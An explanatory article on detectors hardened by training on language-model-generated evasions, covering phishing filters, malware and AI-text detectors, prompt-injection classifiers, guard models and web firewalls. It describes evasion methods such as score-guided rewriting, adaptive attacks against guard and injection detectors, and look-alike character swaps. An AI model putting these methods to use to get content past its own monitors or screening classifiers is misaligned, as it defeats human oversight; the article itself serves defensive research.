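# Detectors trained on model-generated evasions: how well they resist attackers who use language models

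## What are these detectors, and how is their robustness tested?

A detector is a classifier that separates malicious or machine-written content from everything else. Mail providers use detectors to catch phishing, security companies use them to catch malware, and schools use them to catch essays written by chatbots. Developers now also place them around language models, the programs behind chatbots, to screen their inputs and outputs. People try to evade all of these detectors. An evasion is an input that an attacker has altered so that it gets past the detector but still does what the attacker needs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places evasion at the deployment stage, when the model has finished learning and the attacker can change only its input. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack called poisoning.

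Attackers and defenders can both use language models to write evasions in bulk. An attacker can have a model reword a phishing email until the filter lets it through. A defender can do the same thing first, label the rewordings as phishing, and add them to the filter's training data. This is called adversarial training, and the resulting filter is a hardened detector. Whether it resists later attackers who also use language models depends a good deal on what counts as a successful attack and how much effort the tester allows the attacker.

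### Five kinds of detector

Phishing and spam filters analyze messages. In *SoK*, a survey of phishing written by language models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide a lure into a pretext (such as a frozen bank account), a requested action, cues that hurry the reader, and something to act on, such as a link. A rewrite can change every sentence as long as it keeps the lure. If it no longer asks for the password, for example, it is useless to the attacker even if it passes the filter.

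Altered malware must still behave as the original did. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) sets two conditions for an altered Windows file: the detector must classify it as harmless, and the file must keep the semantics of the original. Meeting both is hard because many malware detectors work on features, a list of numbers computed from the program, and an attacker may find numbers that would pass but no working program that produces them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes this as a gap between the feature space and the problem space, where the real programs are. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that read a program's sequence of API calls (its requests to ready-made functions, such as those in the operating system), only adds calls, since removing one could break the program. Not every study checks that the altered program still works. A survey of the field, *Adversarial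 Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), grades attacks on whether the file keeps its format, still runs and still does harm, and marks separately whether anyone verified the last two by experiment. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also lists plausibility and robustness to preprocessing among the conditions, since a defender may clean up a file before classifying it.

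AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. Some are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine writing. Others, which Shill and Nandi (2026) call zero-shot in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, need no labelled examples. They run the passage through a language model and compute a statistic from the probabilities the model assigns to the words. To evade either kind of detector, an attacker has to change the text while keeping its meaning. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) write the attacker's goal for a text *x* and its paraphrase *y* as *p*(*y*) < τ and sim(*x*, *y*) > δ, where *p* is the detector's score, τ is its threshold, and δ is the minimum similarity between the two texts. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), an audit of tools that rewrite machine text to pass as human, notes that earlier studies treat these two goals as a trade-off.

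Prompt-injection detectors protect AI agents, which are language models that read email, open web pages and operate software on a user's behalf. Anyone who can write a calendar entry or a product review can hide an instruction in it, and the agent may follow it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes a setup in which a small classifier screens everything a tool returns before the agent reads it. If the classifier flags the text, the system drops it or stops the task. An evasion must preserve the hidden instruction in a form the agent will still follow. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) calls for testing the instruction inside its host document, because that is how the detector receives it in use.

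Guard models do a similar job against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A guard model is a separate classifier, often a small language model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes input guards such as PromptGuard, which screen the request, from output guards such as LlamaGuard, which screen the request together with the answer. Getting a reworded request past a guard counts as evasion only if the request is still harmful and the target model complies with it.

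### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give an input a score and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, adds up the points assigned to each rule that a message matches, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains. By default, it marks a message as spam at 5 points. Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* calls that default "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. Learned detectors often give an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the input is an attack.

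In this invented example, a phishing filter flags every email that scores 0.80 or more. It flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate emails and 180 of 200 phishing emails. Its false-positive rate, the share of good inputs that it flags, is 1%. Its true-positive rate, the share of bad inputs that it flags, is 90%. An attacker then has a language model rewrite all 200 phishing emails. The filter and threshold stay the same, but the rewrites read more like ordinary business mail, so only 70 of them still score 0.80 or more. The true-positive rate falls to 35%, while the false-positive rate stays at 1% because the legitimate emails haven't changed.

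The defender could lower the threshold to catch more of the rewrites, but the filter would then flag more legitimate emails too. At 0.55, for example, it might catch 160 of the rewrites and flag 120 of the 1,000 legitimate emails. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the traffic, and in most traffic the good inputs vastly outnumber the bad. If 100 phishing emails arrive among 10,000 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 false alarms, more than the 90 phishing emails that the filter caught at its best. The 12% rate at the lower threshold would mean 1,200. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives this as its reason for reporting the true-positive rate at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and Liu reports it at 1% for the same reason. Ranganath and Ramesh add that a false alarm from an AI-text detector can wrongly implicate a human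 writer.

Results also depend on how the tester sets the threshold. Shill and Nandi set it at the 99th percentile of scores on half of their unaltered human texts, then measure everything on the other half. *PVDetector* (2026) calibrates on 100 benign queries and tests on the rest. Liu picks the threshold on the same benign inputs used in the test, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a real deployment would have to choose in advance. Refitting the threshold for every attack is worse. Shill and Nandi object that this hides any change in the false-positive rate, because the new threshold compensates for it. They also apply each attack to human text, arguing that honest writers run their work through grammar correction and formatting too. In the phishing example, the 1% false-positive rate holds only for legitimate mail that nobody has reworded.

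Some studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also means that a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch few bad inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

The attack success rate is less clear-cut, because the same experiment can yield several defensible figures. Ranganath and Ramesh define it as one minus the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, which in the example gives 65%, or 130 of 200. But 20 of the phishing emails had passed the filter before anyone rewrote them. If those 20 still pass, rewriting got 110 of the 180 emails the filter had caught past it, or 61%. And if 26 of the 130 successful rewrites have lost their link or their request, only 104 of the 200 both pass the filter and still work as phishing, or 52%.

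The choice of what counts as a successful attack matters even more when the detector screens inputs to a language model, because an input can evade the detector and then fail to influence the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, counts only evasion, because any later harm depends on the model and its setting. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, counts an adaptive attack as successful when at least one attempt satisfies a check on the attacker's goal, and reports success on the first attempt separately. A success rate for the best of many attempts is not comparable to one for a single attempt, even when both are called attack success rate.

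### Hand-built and hardened detectors

A hand-built detector uses rules, signatures, keywords or features that people wrote or chose. The line between hand-built and learned detectors is not sharp. People write SpamAssassin's rules, but a genetic algorithm set the points for each rule in versions up to 3.0.0, and a perceptron, a very simple neural network, has set them since, according to the Apache SpamAssassin wiki. SpamAssassin still counts as hand-built because people decided what it looks for. Zero-shot AI-text detectors are harder to classify. A person chose the formula, but a trained language model supplies the probabilities, and there is no labelled training set to which a defender could add evasions.

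A hardened detector differs from a hand-built one in two ways, because it is learned rather than hand-written and it has also trained on evasions. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show how much the evasions helped. Measuring that requires a third detector, which is the same classifier trained on the same ordinary data without the evasions. Suppose that, in the phishing example, an old keyword filter catches 40 of the 200 rewrites, the classifier trained without evasions catches 70, and the hardened classifier catches 150. Of the 110 extra catches the hardened classifier makes over the filter, 30 come from using a learned classifier and 80 from the adversarial training. If the classifier trained without evasions had caught 140, the hardened one would still beat the filter by 110, but the adversarial training would account for only 10 of those catches.

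The comparison also needs equal false-positive rates. Retraining shifts a classifier's scores, so the tester has to set a new threshold for each detector using the same legitimate mail, then keep it fixed for every attack. Otherwise, a detector that simply flags more of all mail will appear robust. A stricter experiment would add an equal number of ordinary phishing emails to the comparison classifier's training data, to test whether the benefit comes from having more examples rather than from having evasive ones.

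A fair comparison also lets the maintainers of a hand-built filter respond to the evasions by writing new rules or refitting the points assigned to existing ones. Otherwise, only the learned detector has been updated for the attack. Shire and Kim run a rule-based heuristic alongside their learned detectors, but explicitly as a lower bound, so beating it is weak evidence that a learned detector would beat a maintained filter.

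### Four tests, from easy to hard

The mildest test uses new evasions made by the generator that supplied the training set, with the same language model and instructions applied to different emails. This is a static attack, since nobody revises the evasions against the hardened detector. The test can go wrong if rewrites of the same original end up in both the training data and the test data, so Shire and Kim keep each family of related inputs on one side of the split. A detector that passes has learned to separate this generator's output from legitimate mail, but it may have done so by learning a habit of the generator. If the rewrites tend to open with the same courteous sentence, for example, the detector can do very well by spotting that sentence, but it will do badly when another model leaves it out.

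A transferred attack checks for this by using evasions from a different model or method, still without any feedback from the hardened detector. Chen and colleagues call for defences evaluated across generators and ways of using them. Researchers also speak of transfer when an evasion that beat one detector beats another. For example, Ranganath and Ramesh train a paraphrasing model on the scores of two detectors, then run it, with one attempt per text, against those two and two others not used in training. The attack makes no queries during the test, but it has already had feedback from the first pair, whereas it has to rely on transfer against the held-out pair.

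In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the evasion against the detector being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: full knowledge of the model's internals, its output scores, or only its final output, which for a detector is the verdict. With scores, the attacker can see whether each change helped and improve the evasion step by step, while a verdict shows only whether an attempt got through.

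Even that much is useful to an attacker. The hardened filter above caught 150 of 200 rewrites, so a single rewrite gets past it a quarter of the time. An attacker who makes ten rewrites of one email and keeps any that passes would succeed with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, if the attempts were independent. They are not quite independent, since versions of one email share much of their content, and the true figure could be much lower. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than one who repeats blindly. The 75% detection rate was measured on rewrites that nobody had selected for getting past the filter, which is how an adaptive attacker would choose them. Liu, who tests with static attacks, therefore calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds.

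Adaptive attacks make detectors harder to compare. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out that an attacker who optimises against each defence separately ends up with different prompts for each, so the defences no longer face the same inputs. Under adaptive attack, a hardened filter and a hand-built one can be compared only by what the attacker achieves against each with the same access and number of tries. Adaptive attacks are also not always a harder test than transferred ones, since a weak adaptive attack with few queries may do less damage than a transferred attack from a much stronger model. Nasr and colleagues stress that a failed attack never proves a defence robust.

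The hardest test repeats the adaptive attack over several rounds. In each round, the defender retrains the detector on the evasions that got through, and the attacker starts again on the new version. Each version needs to be tested on new adaptive evasions, old evasions and ordinary mail, because a classifier can stop catching old evasions or raise more false alarms as it learns to catch new ones. A detector that withstood one adaptive attack may still do poorly in this test. More than one round is needed to tell whether retraining leaves the attacker with fewer ways through each time or closes one way and opens another.

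## How are evasions generated and used for training?

In adversarial training, the defender takes each known attack, searches as an attacker would for the rewrite that the current detector handles worst, and then adjusts the detector to handle it better. This is a min-max problem, because the search maximises the detector's loss and training minimises that maximum.

### The training objective

Suppose a detector with adjustable parameters θ gives an input *x* a score *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is −ln *p*(*x*) on an attack and −ln(1 − *p*(*x*)) on a good input. A confidently caught attack therefore has a loss near zero, and the loss grows as the score falls. The inner step takes an attack *x* and searches *R*(*x*), the set of rewrites that would still work as attacks, for the one with the highest loss:

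*x*\* = the *x*′ in *R*(*x*) that maximises −ln *p*(*x*′)

This is simply the working rewrite with the lowest score. The outer step changes θ to lower the loss on such rewrites. If the detector trained on nothing else, it might get worse at recognising attacks in their original wording, so Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, give the evasions a share α of the weight and the ordinary data the rest. In simplified notation, they choose θ to minimise

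α · *E*(θ) + (1 − α) · *O*(θ)

where *O* is the loss on the ordinary training data and *E* is the loss on the same data with a rewrite in place of each attack. At α = 0 the evasions drop out and this is ordinary training. At α = 1 the detector trains only on rewritten attacks and good inputs, and never on an attack as it was first written.

Even a small α can change the detector a lot. If an attack scores 0.95 and its worst rewrite scores 0.52, their losses are about 0.05 and 0.65. With α at 0.1, the rewrite gets a tenth of the weight but contributes 0.065 to the total loss, more than the original's 0.046. Liu and colleagues tested values of α from 0.001 to 0.4.

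The two steps depend on each other, because changing θ may change which rewrite is the worst. Full adversarial training therefore alternates between them, updating the detector on the current evasions and then searching for new ones. A defender who generates the evasions once and reuses them avoids repeating the search, but later updates are no longer based on the detector's current weaknesses.

### Why the inner step needs a language model

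For images, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and small changes still leave a valid image. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, but a detector represents a passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be. The same gradient method therefore works on the embedding. It searches for the change δ that most raises the loss without changing any single number by more than a small amount ε.

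The altered list may not be the embedding of any sentence. If a matching sentence exists, it may not contain the same instruction. Liu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, although in their experiments training on altered embeddings did nearly as well as training on paraphrases. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, a system that maps the altered embeddings back to real words. Malware detectors have the same gap between feature space and problem space, and small errors matter more in code because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

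A language model avoids the problem by writing real text or code from the start, and the defender can instruct it to preserve the request or the program's behaviour. However, the defender usually can no longer use the gradient, so the inner step becomes a search for the highest-loss rewrite among those the model proposes. A detector may have a low loss on all of these and a high loss on a wording the model never produced. How close the search gets to the true maximum depends on how the defender generates the candidates, and there are four main ways to do this.

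### Paraphrasing without feedback

The simplest way is to ask a language model to reword each attack, without using the detector. Liu and colleagues did this with malicious instructions hidden in documents. For every pair of document and instruction, they requested three rewrites in each of seven styles, 21 in all, and told the model to preserve the attacker's goal. They discarded unparseable and duplicate answers, put each remaining rewrite in place of the original instruction, and labelled it malicious. They generated this set once, before training, and used it for every value of α.

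This procedure does not maximise the detector's loss, so many of the paraphrases may not evade detection. Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *OUTFOX*, used DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, to rewrite essays written by ChatGPT. One older detector, trained on ChatGPT text, caught 70.6% of the original essays but only 3.4% of the paraphrases, with a false-positive rate of 20.8%. Another, which OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output, caught 90.0% of the originals and 97.0% of the paraphrases, with a false-positive rate of 8.4%. DIPPER's paraphrases would have been poor training material for the second detector, because an input that a detector already catches has a low loss and changes the detector little when added to the training data.

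### Rewriting guided by the detector's score

The defender can instead score each rewrite with the detector and keep the ones that score lowest. This comes closer to the inner step, provided the defender also checks that the rewrites still work as attacks. In a hypothetical example, a phishing filter flags emails that score 0.80 or more, and the original email scores 0.95. A language model writes four versions, the defender keeps the lowest-scoring one that still works as an attack, and the model rewrites that version.

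| Round | Rewrite | Score | Still asks for the password, with a link? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.88 | Yes | Dropped |
| 1 | B | 0.31 | No, it has become a general reminder about security | Rejected |
| 1 | C | 0.83 | Yes | Kept; round 2 starts from it |
| 1 | D | 0.86 | Yes | Dropped |
| 2 | E | 0.79 | Yes | Dropped |
| 2 | F | 0.52 | Yes | Kept; goes into the training data as phishing |
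| 2 | G | 0.44 | No, the link is gone | Rejected |
| 2 | H | 0.85 | Yes | Dropped |

In both rounds, the lowest score belongs to an email that is no longer phishing, because the easiest way to make a phishing email look harmless is to remove what makes it harmful. A search that used only the score would have chosen B in the first round and never reached F. The search in this example is also greedy, so it drops D after one round even though a rewrite of D might have scored lower than F.

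Selection can also happen word by word within a text. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), a language model paraphrases a machine-written passage and proposes up to 50 candidates for each next token (a word or part of one). A detector scores the text so far with each candidate attached, and the program keeps the candidate that makes the text look most human. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared a sample of the results with the originals and rated 87% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Cheng and colleagues built this as an attack, but they suggest it could also supply training data for detectors.

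### OUTFOX: an attacker and a detector that exchange examples

In both procedures so far, the rewriting model never improves. Two projects from July 2023 used an attacker that learns. AI-text detectors were performing poorly that year. OpenAI's classifier, released in January, caught 26% of machine-written text in a set of difficult cases while flagging 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July. Researchers had also shown that a paraphrasing model could get machine text past several other detectors.

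Koike and colleagues (AAAI 2024) used ChatGPT as both the attacker and the detector. Both learned in context, from labelled examples in their prompts, without any change to their parameters. The data came from 15,400 essay questions, each with one essay by an American school student and one by a language model. First, the detector labelled machine-written training essays as human or machine. Next, the attacker received ten of these essays on similar questions, with the detector's labels, and wrote a new essay meant to pass as human. Finally, the detector received ten labelled essays (five by students, two ordinary machine essays and three by the attacker) and classified the test essays.

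Adding the attacker's essays to the training data raised the share of attacks the detector caught from 24.8% to 69.6% of the 500 in the test set. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%, or from 6 to 14 of the 500 student essays. The detector gives only a label, so there was no threshold to adjust to make the two false-positive rates equal, but eight more false positives cannot account for 224 more attacks caught. Detection of ordinary ChatGPT essays fell from 94.0% to 92.4%.

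These attacks were a fairly easy test for the hardened detector because they came from the same attacker that supplied its training examples, and that attacker had learned from the labels of the *unhardened* detector. The framework allows the attacker and the detector to keep adapting to each other, but Koike and colleagues ran only one round.

### RADAR: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning

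In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a paraphraser and a detector against each other over many rounds, updating the parameters of both. They first took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each one, which gave them a matching set of machine-written texts. The paraphraser started as the language model T5-large, and the detector started as RoBERTa-large.

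In each round, the paraphraser rewrites a batch of machine texts, and the detector estimates the probability that a human wrote each result. The paraphraser receives that probability as its reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so that rewrites with above-average rewards become more likely. An added entropy term encourages varied output, so the paraphraser is less likely to rely on one kind of rewrite. The detector then trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the new paraphrases. Training stops when the detector no longer improves on a validation set.

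The detector's loss gives human text a weight of 1 and the original and paraphrased machine texts a weight of 0.5 each. This is the weighted objective above with α = 0.5, except that it uses the paraphraser's current output instead of the worst rewrite. The paraphraser keeps learning from the latest detector, so its evasions adapt to the detector's changes, as the min-max problem requires.

Hu and colleagues trained one such detector for each of eight language models and reported the average AUROC on four datasets. They compared RADAR with six existing detectors:

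| Machine text | RADAR | Best of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| Not paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo, not used in training | 0.857 | 0.651 |

The last row is the most informative because GPT-3.5-Turbo had no part in the training, but it is only a transferred attack. The comparison also omits the same classifier trained without the paraphrases, so it does not show how much the adversarial training helped. AUROC does not measure how many machine texts RADAR would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

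### What later tests of RADAR found

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested RADAR on *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million machine-written texts, at a false-positive rate of 5%. RADAR caught 70.9% of unaltered machine texts and 67.3% of those paraphrased by DIPPER. Swapping some letters for look-alikes from other alphabets lowered its detection rate to 59.3%, the largest drop among the attacks for which the benchmark gives detailed figures. The same attack lowered the rate for OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which is also built on RoBERTa-large, from 56.7% to 21.3%, and for Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, from 79.6% to 37.7%. RADAR had never trained on look-alike letters, so this is fairly good evidence that it is more robust than most detectors. Dugan and colleagues credit its adversarial training.

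Although RADAR was steadier, Binoculars and the GPT-2 detector both caught more paraphrased text (80.3% and 72.9%), the kind of attack RADAR had trained for. RADAR also caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its movie reviews. No attacker had altered those reviews, so a detector can resist evasion and still miss ordinary inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

Cheng and colleagues applied a stricter limit of 1% false positives and attacked RADAR with their score-guided rewriting:

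| Machine text | RADAR's true-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.4% | 0.767 |
| Plain paraphrase | 14.0% | 0.881 |
| Rewriting guided by RADAR's own scores | 3.1% | 0.723 |
| Rewriting guided by one of three other detectors | 4.4% to 8.0% | 0.768 to 0.826 |

RADAR withstood the plain paraphrase, as Hu and colleagues had found, but mostly failed against the guided rewriting, even when the guidance came from a different detector. Its detection rate was only 12.4% before any attack, so the 64% cut that Cheng and colleagues report for one version of their attack is a fall from 12.4% to 4.4%.

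When other detectors guided the evasion, RADAR's AUROC was no lower than on unaltered text, while its true-positive rate fell by a third or more. RADAR still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but it gave fewer machine texts the very high scores needed to flag them without also flagging human writers.

### What can go wrong in the training data

Every method here labels a rewrite as malicious because the original was malicious, which is wrong if the rewrite no longer contains the attack. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 rewritten phishing emails no longer ask for anything. A filter trained on all 1,000 learns from those 150 to flag harmless mail, and false positives will rise if real banks send similar emails. Testing can miss this problem when the test set comes from the same generator, because it contains the same kind of mislabeled emails and counts flagging them as correct.

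The risk is small for AI-text detectors, because a paraphrase that drifts off the subject is still machine-written and its label remains true. RADAR's reward therefore doesn't need a term for meaning, and it has none, although a student would not hand in a garbled essay. The risk is greater for prompt-injection detectors, because a rewritten injection must still contain an instruction that an agent will follow. Liu and colleagues rely on the paraphrasing model to preserve the injection's goal and do not test the rewrites on an agent. A defender could run each rewrite against an agent with no detector and keep those that succeed, but this would take many more model calls.

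A separate problem is that correctly labelled evasions may lack variety. When Koike and colleagues gave their detector DIPPER paraphrases as examples, instead of essays from their own OUTFOX attacker, it caught 79.6% of DIPPER paraphrases, up from 66.2% with no evasions among its examples. However, it caught 20.8% of the OUTFOX attacker's essays, slightly fewer than the 24.8% it caught with no evasions among its examples. Examples from the OUTFOX attacker did help against DIPPER, raising detection of its paraphrases to 72.4%. Koike and colleagues suggest that their attacker covers a wider range because it writes new essays instead of rewording old ones. That is plausible, but their attacker was also the stronger of the two, and the experiment does not separate variety from strength. Li and colleagues criticise both RADAR and OUTFOX more generally for defending only against attacks known in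 advance. RADAR's steady performance against look-alike letters suggests that this criticism is slightly overstated in its case.

The third problem is that a detector may learn patterns typical of the generator's output, which a static test with the same generator would not reveal. If people wrote all the legitimate mail in the training data, a phishing filter with this fault would also flag legitimate email that employees had polished with the same model.

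Research on AI-text detection provides some indirect evidence of this. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors do best on text that resembles their training data. In five kinds of writing, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector caught over 95% of GPT-2's output but seldom more than 60% of other models' text. RADAR's results are consistent with this. Its AUROC was higher on its paraphraser's output (0.922) than on unparaphrased machine text (0.856), even though the paraphraser was trained specifically to evade it. The most likely explanation is that paraphrasing leaves traces and RADAR had learned to recognise them. Some of those traces must be common to many paraphrasers, because otherwise RADAR would have had more trouble with GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites.

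A defender can test a phishing filter for this problem by having the same model rewrite legitimate emails. If the filter flags many more of the rewrites than of the originals, it has learned the model's style. The defender can then add the rewrites to the training data, labelled as legitimate, so that the style appears in both classes and no longer distinguishes them. This remedy is not available for AI-text detectors, at least under Hu and colleagues' definition, which counts a machine paraphrase of a human text as machine-written.

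## Do these detectors beat hand-built ones?

Detectors trained on evasions have generally caught more evasions than hand-built ones, at least when the evasions resemble those they trained on. The best-controlled comparison comes from web firewalls. A classifier that took expert-written rules as its inputs and trained on evasions caught nearly twice as many disguised attacks as the rules alone. However, the attacker in that experiment was a search program that made small random edits. The nearest comparison with a language model as the attacker, on phishing email, is much less well controlled, and much of the apparent gap may come from the experiment's design.

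### Phishing filters and rephrased email

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) took 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones from a public collection and had GPT-4o rephrase the phishing emails. One version of the prompt contained only instructions, and the other also included three examples of emails rewritten to get past filters. GPT-4o could change the subject and body but not the sender.

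They ran the originals and the rewrites through Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial email security product. They also tested three simple classifiers trained on ordinary phishing. The rewrites made with examples did the most damage:

| Detector | Originals missed (of 600) | Rewrites missed (of 600) | Legitimate emails flagged (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | 8 | 95 | 42 |
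| Gmail | 11 | 117 | 27 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 135 | 26 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 140 | 46 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 179 | 58 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 182 | 41 |

The three classifiers score an email by its words, and the rewrites replaced words such as "urgent" with the vocabulary of routine account notices. The filters still caught 78% to 84% of the rewrites, while the classifiers caught 70% to 77%. Learned detectors therefore had no advantage before training on evasions. The support vector machine missed more phishing than SpamAssassin and flagged more than twice as many legitimate emails.

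Rephrasing weakened detection less on a second collection, of 400 longer fraud emails. Proofpoint missed 24 of the rewrites made with examples, Gmail 51, SpamAssassin 60, and the classifiers between 64 and 82. Afane and colleagues also asked five language models to classify the same emails. Llama 3 did best, with 33 misses, and Gemini missed 89. Proofpoint missed fewer than any of the language models, but it flagged 32 of the 400 legitimate emails, while Llama 3 flagged 8.

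Afane and colleagues then retrained the three classifiers on data that included rewrites by GPT-4 or Llama 3. Their accuracy on a test set of rephrased phishing rose by about 10 to 13 percentage points, and the support vector machine reached 94.4%. SpamAssassin caught 77.5% of the rewrites in the table above, so adversarial training appears to have made a weak classifier much more accurate than a hand-built filter.

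### Problems with the phishing comparison

The published counts contain an error. Afane and colleagues define true positives as phishing emails caught and false negatives as phishing emails missed, so the two should add up to 600, but for Gmail on the original emails they are 573 and 11. True positives and false positives do add up to 600, as do true negatives and false negatives, and rephrasing the phishing emails changes only the second pair. The table most likely swaps the columns for true positives and true negatives, and the percentages above assume this. The swap doesn't affect the number of misses, but it makes the published detection rates on the rewrites slightly too high. Gmail's published rate is 83.0%, but it caught 483 of 600, which is 80.5%.

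A more serious problem is that the filters and the retrained classifiers may not have been tested on the same emails. Afane and colleagues describe the final test set only as phishing that a language model rephrased to evade detection. Before retraining, the support vector machine scored about 81.5% on it. The same kind of classifier had caught 70.2% of the rewrites made with examples and 88.8% of those made without them. The final test set was therefore probably easier than the one on which SpamAssassin caught 77.5%, so SpamAssassin might also have done better on it.

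The final test set also contained only phishing, so a classifier that flagged every email would have scored 100%. There is no false-positive rate for the retrained classifiers, so we can't tell how much legitimate email they flag. They may flag too much of it, because the rewrites imitate ordinary business email.

Of the three filters, only SpamAssassin is a reasonable stand-in for a hand-built detector, because people wrote its rules. Gmail's filter and Proofpoint combine rules with machine learning. Nobody added rules to SpamAssassin or refitted its rule scores in response to the rewrites, so only the classifiers had a chance to adapt. Nobody attacked the classifiers again after retraining, either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a hardened classifier beats a maintained filter, though it is good evidence that rephrasing hurts many kinds of detector and that training on rephrased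 phishing helps against similar rephrasing.

Dugan and colleagues' RAID benchmark tested AI-text detectors on the same text, and whether Binoculars or RADAR did better depended on the attack. Binoculars, which is only partly hand-built, caught more of the paraphrases, even though RADAR had trained on paraphrases. RADAR caught more of the text in which letters had been swapped for look-alikes.

### Expert-written rules with learned weights

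Web application firewalls allow a cleaner comparison. They inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. In one such attack, SQL injection, someone enters a fragment of a database command into a form and a badly written site runs it. Many firewalls use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules written by security experts. Each of its 62 rules against SQL injection looks for a pattern of characters. A rule that matches adds 2 to 5 points to the request's score, depending on how severe the experts consider the attack, and the firewall blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. An operator can choose among four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the level below.

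*ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules but replaced the experts' points with weights learned from data. It represented each request as a list of zeros and ones showing which rules had matched, then trained classifiers on those lists. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the full rule set with the experts' points caught 68.55% of attacks, while the best classifier caught 99.45%.

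That comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because the experts' points work better with fewer rules. At the lowest paranoia level, with only 20 rules active, they caught 92.50% of attacks, so the classifier's gain over the best hand-built setting was about 7 percentage points. The extra rules also match legitimate requests, and under the experts' system a match can only raise a request's suspicion score, whereas a classifier can give an unhelpful rule a zero or negative weight. No attacker was trying to evade either system in this comparison.

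*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) added an attacker, WAF-A-MoLE, a program that makes random edits to a malicious query without changing what the query does. It tests each version against the firewall and keeps the edits that lower the firewall's score, with up to 2,000 tries. The program makes only seven kinds of edit, so it explores far fewer variations than a language model could. But its evasions should still work as attacks, which isn't assured for a phishing email rephrased by a language model.

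For adversarial training, Floris and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the malicious training queries, depending on the dataset, with evasions found in this way. They then ran the search afresh against each finished detector, including the hardened ones. This was an adaptive attack with access to scores, which the phishing study lacked. These are the true-positive rates at 1% false positives, with the best paranoia level for the experts' points and all the rules for the classifiers:

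| Detector | Dataset 1, unaltered | Dataset 1, under attack | Dataset 2, unaltered | Dataset 2, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with the experts' points | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Rules with a learned classifier | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| The same classifier after adversarial training | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

The classifier here is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. On the first dataset, the adversarially trained version caught 84.9% of evasions, while the rules alone caught 45.9%. Floris and colleagues describe this as 85% more robust, which is the relative increase. Of the 39-percentage-point gain, about 18 points came from replacing the experts' scores with a learned classifier, and 21 came from adversarial training.

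The total gain on the second dataset was similar, at 36 points, but only 8 came from adversarial training. That dataset probably better reflects practice, because its legitimate requests came from real web traffic, while a program generated those in the first. Adversarial training did not worsen performance on unaltered attacks in either dataset.

### Why the hardened firewall resisted the attack

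Part of the gain comes from spreading the weight across more rules. Suppose a request matches five rules and the firewall blocks any score above 5. If one rule carries 6 points and the other four carry 1 each, the request scores 10, but an attacker who stops the heaviest rule from matching lowers the score to 4 and gets through. If all five rules carry 2 points, the request still scores 10, but stopping any one rule from matching only lowers the score to 8, which the firewall still blocks.

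In general, if a detector adds up weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the rules that match, an attacker who can change the outcome of at most λ rules can lower the score by no more than

λ · max |*wⱼ*|

where max |*wⱼ*| is the size of the largest weight. Adding this quantity to the training loss penalises large individual weights. For a linear classifier, it takes the place of the search for the worst evasion, so a defender can train against this idealised attacker without generating any evasions at all.

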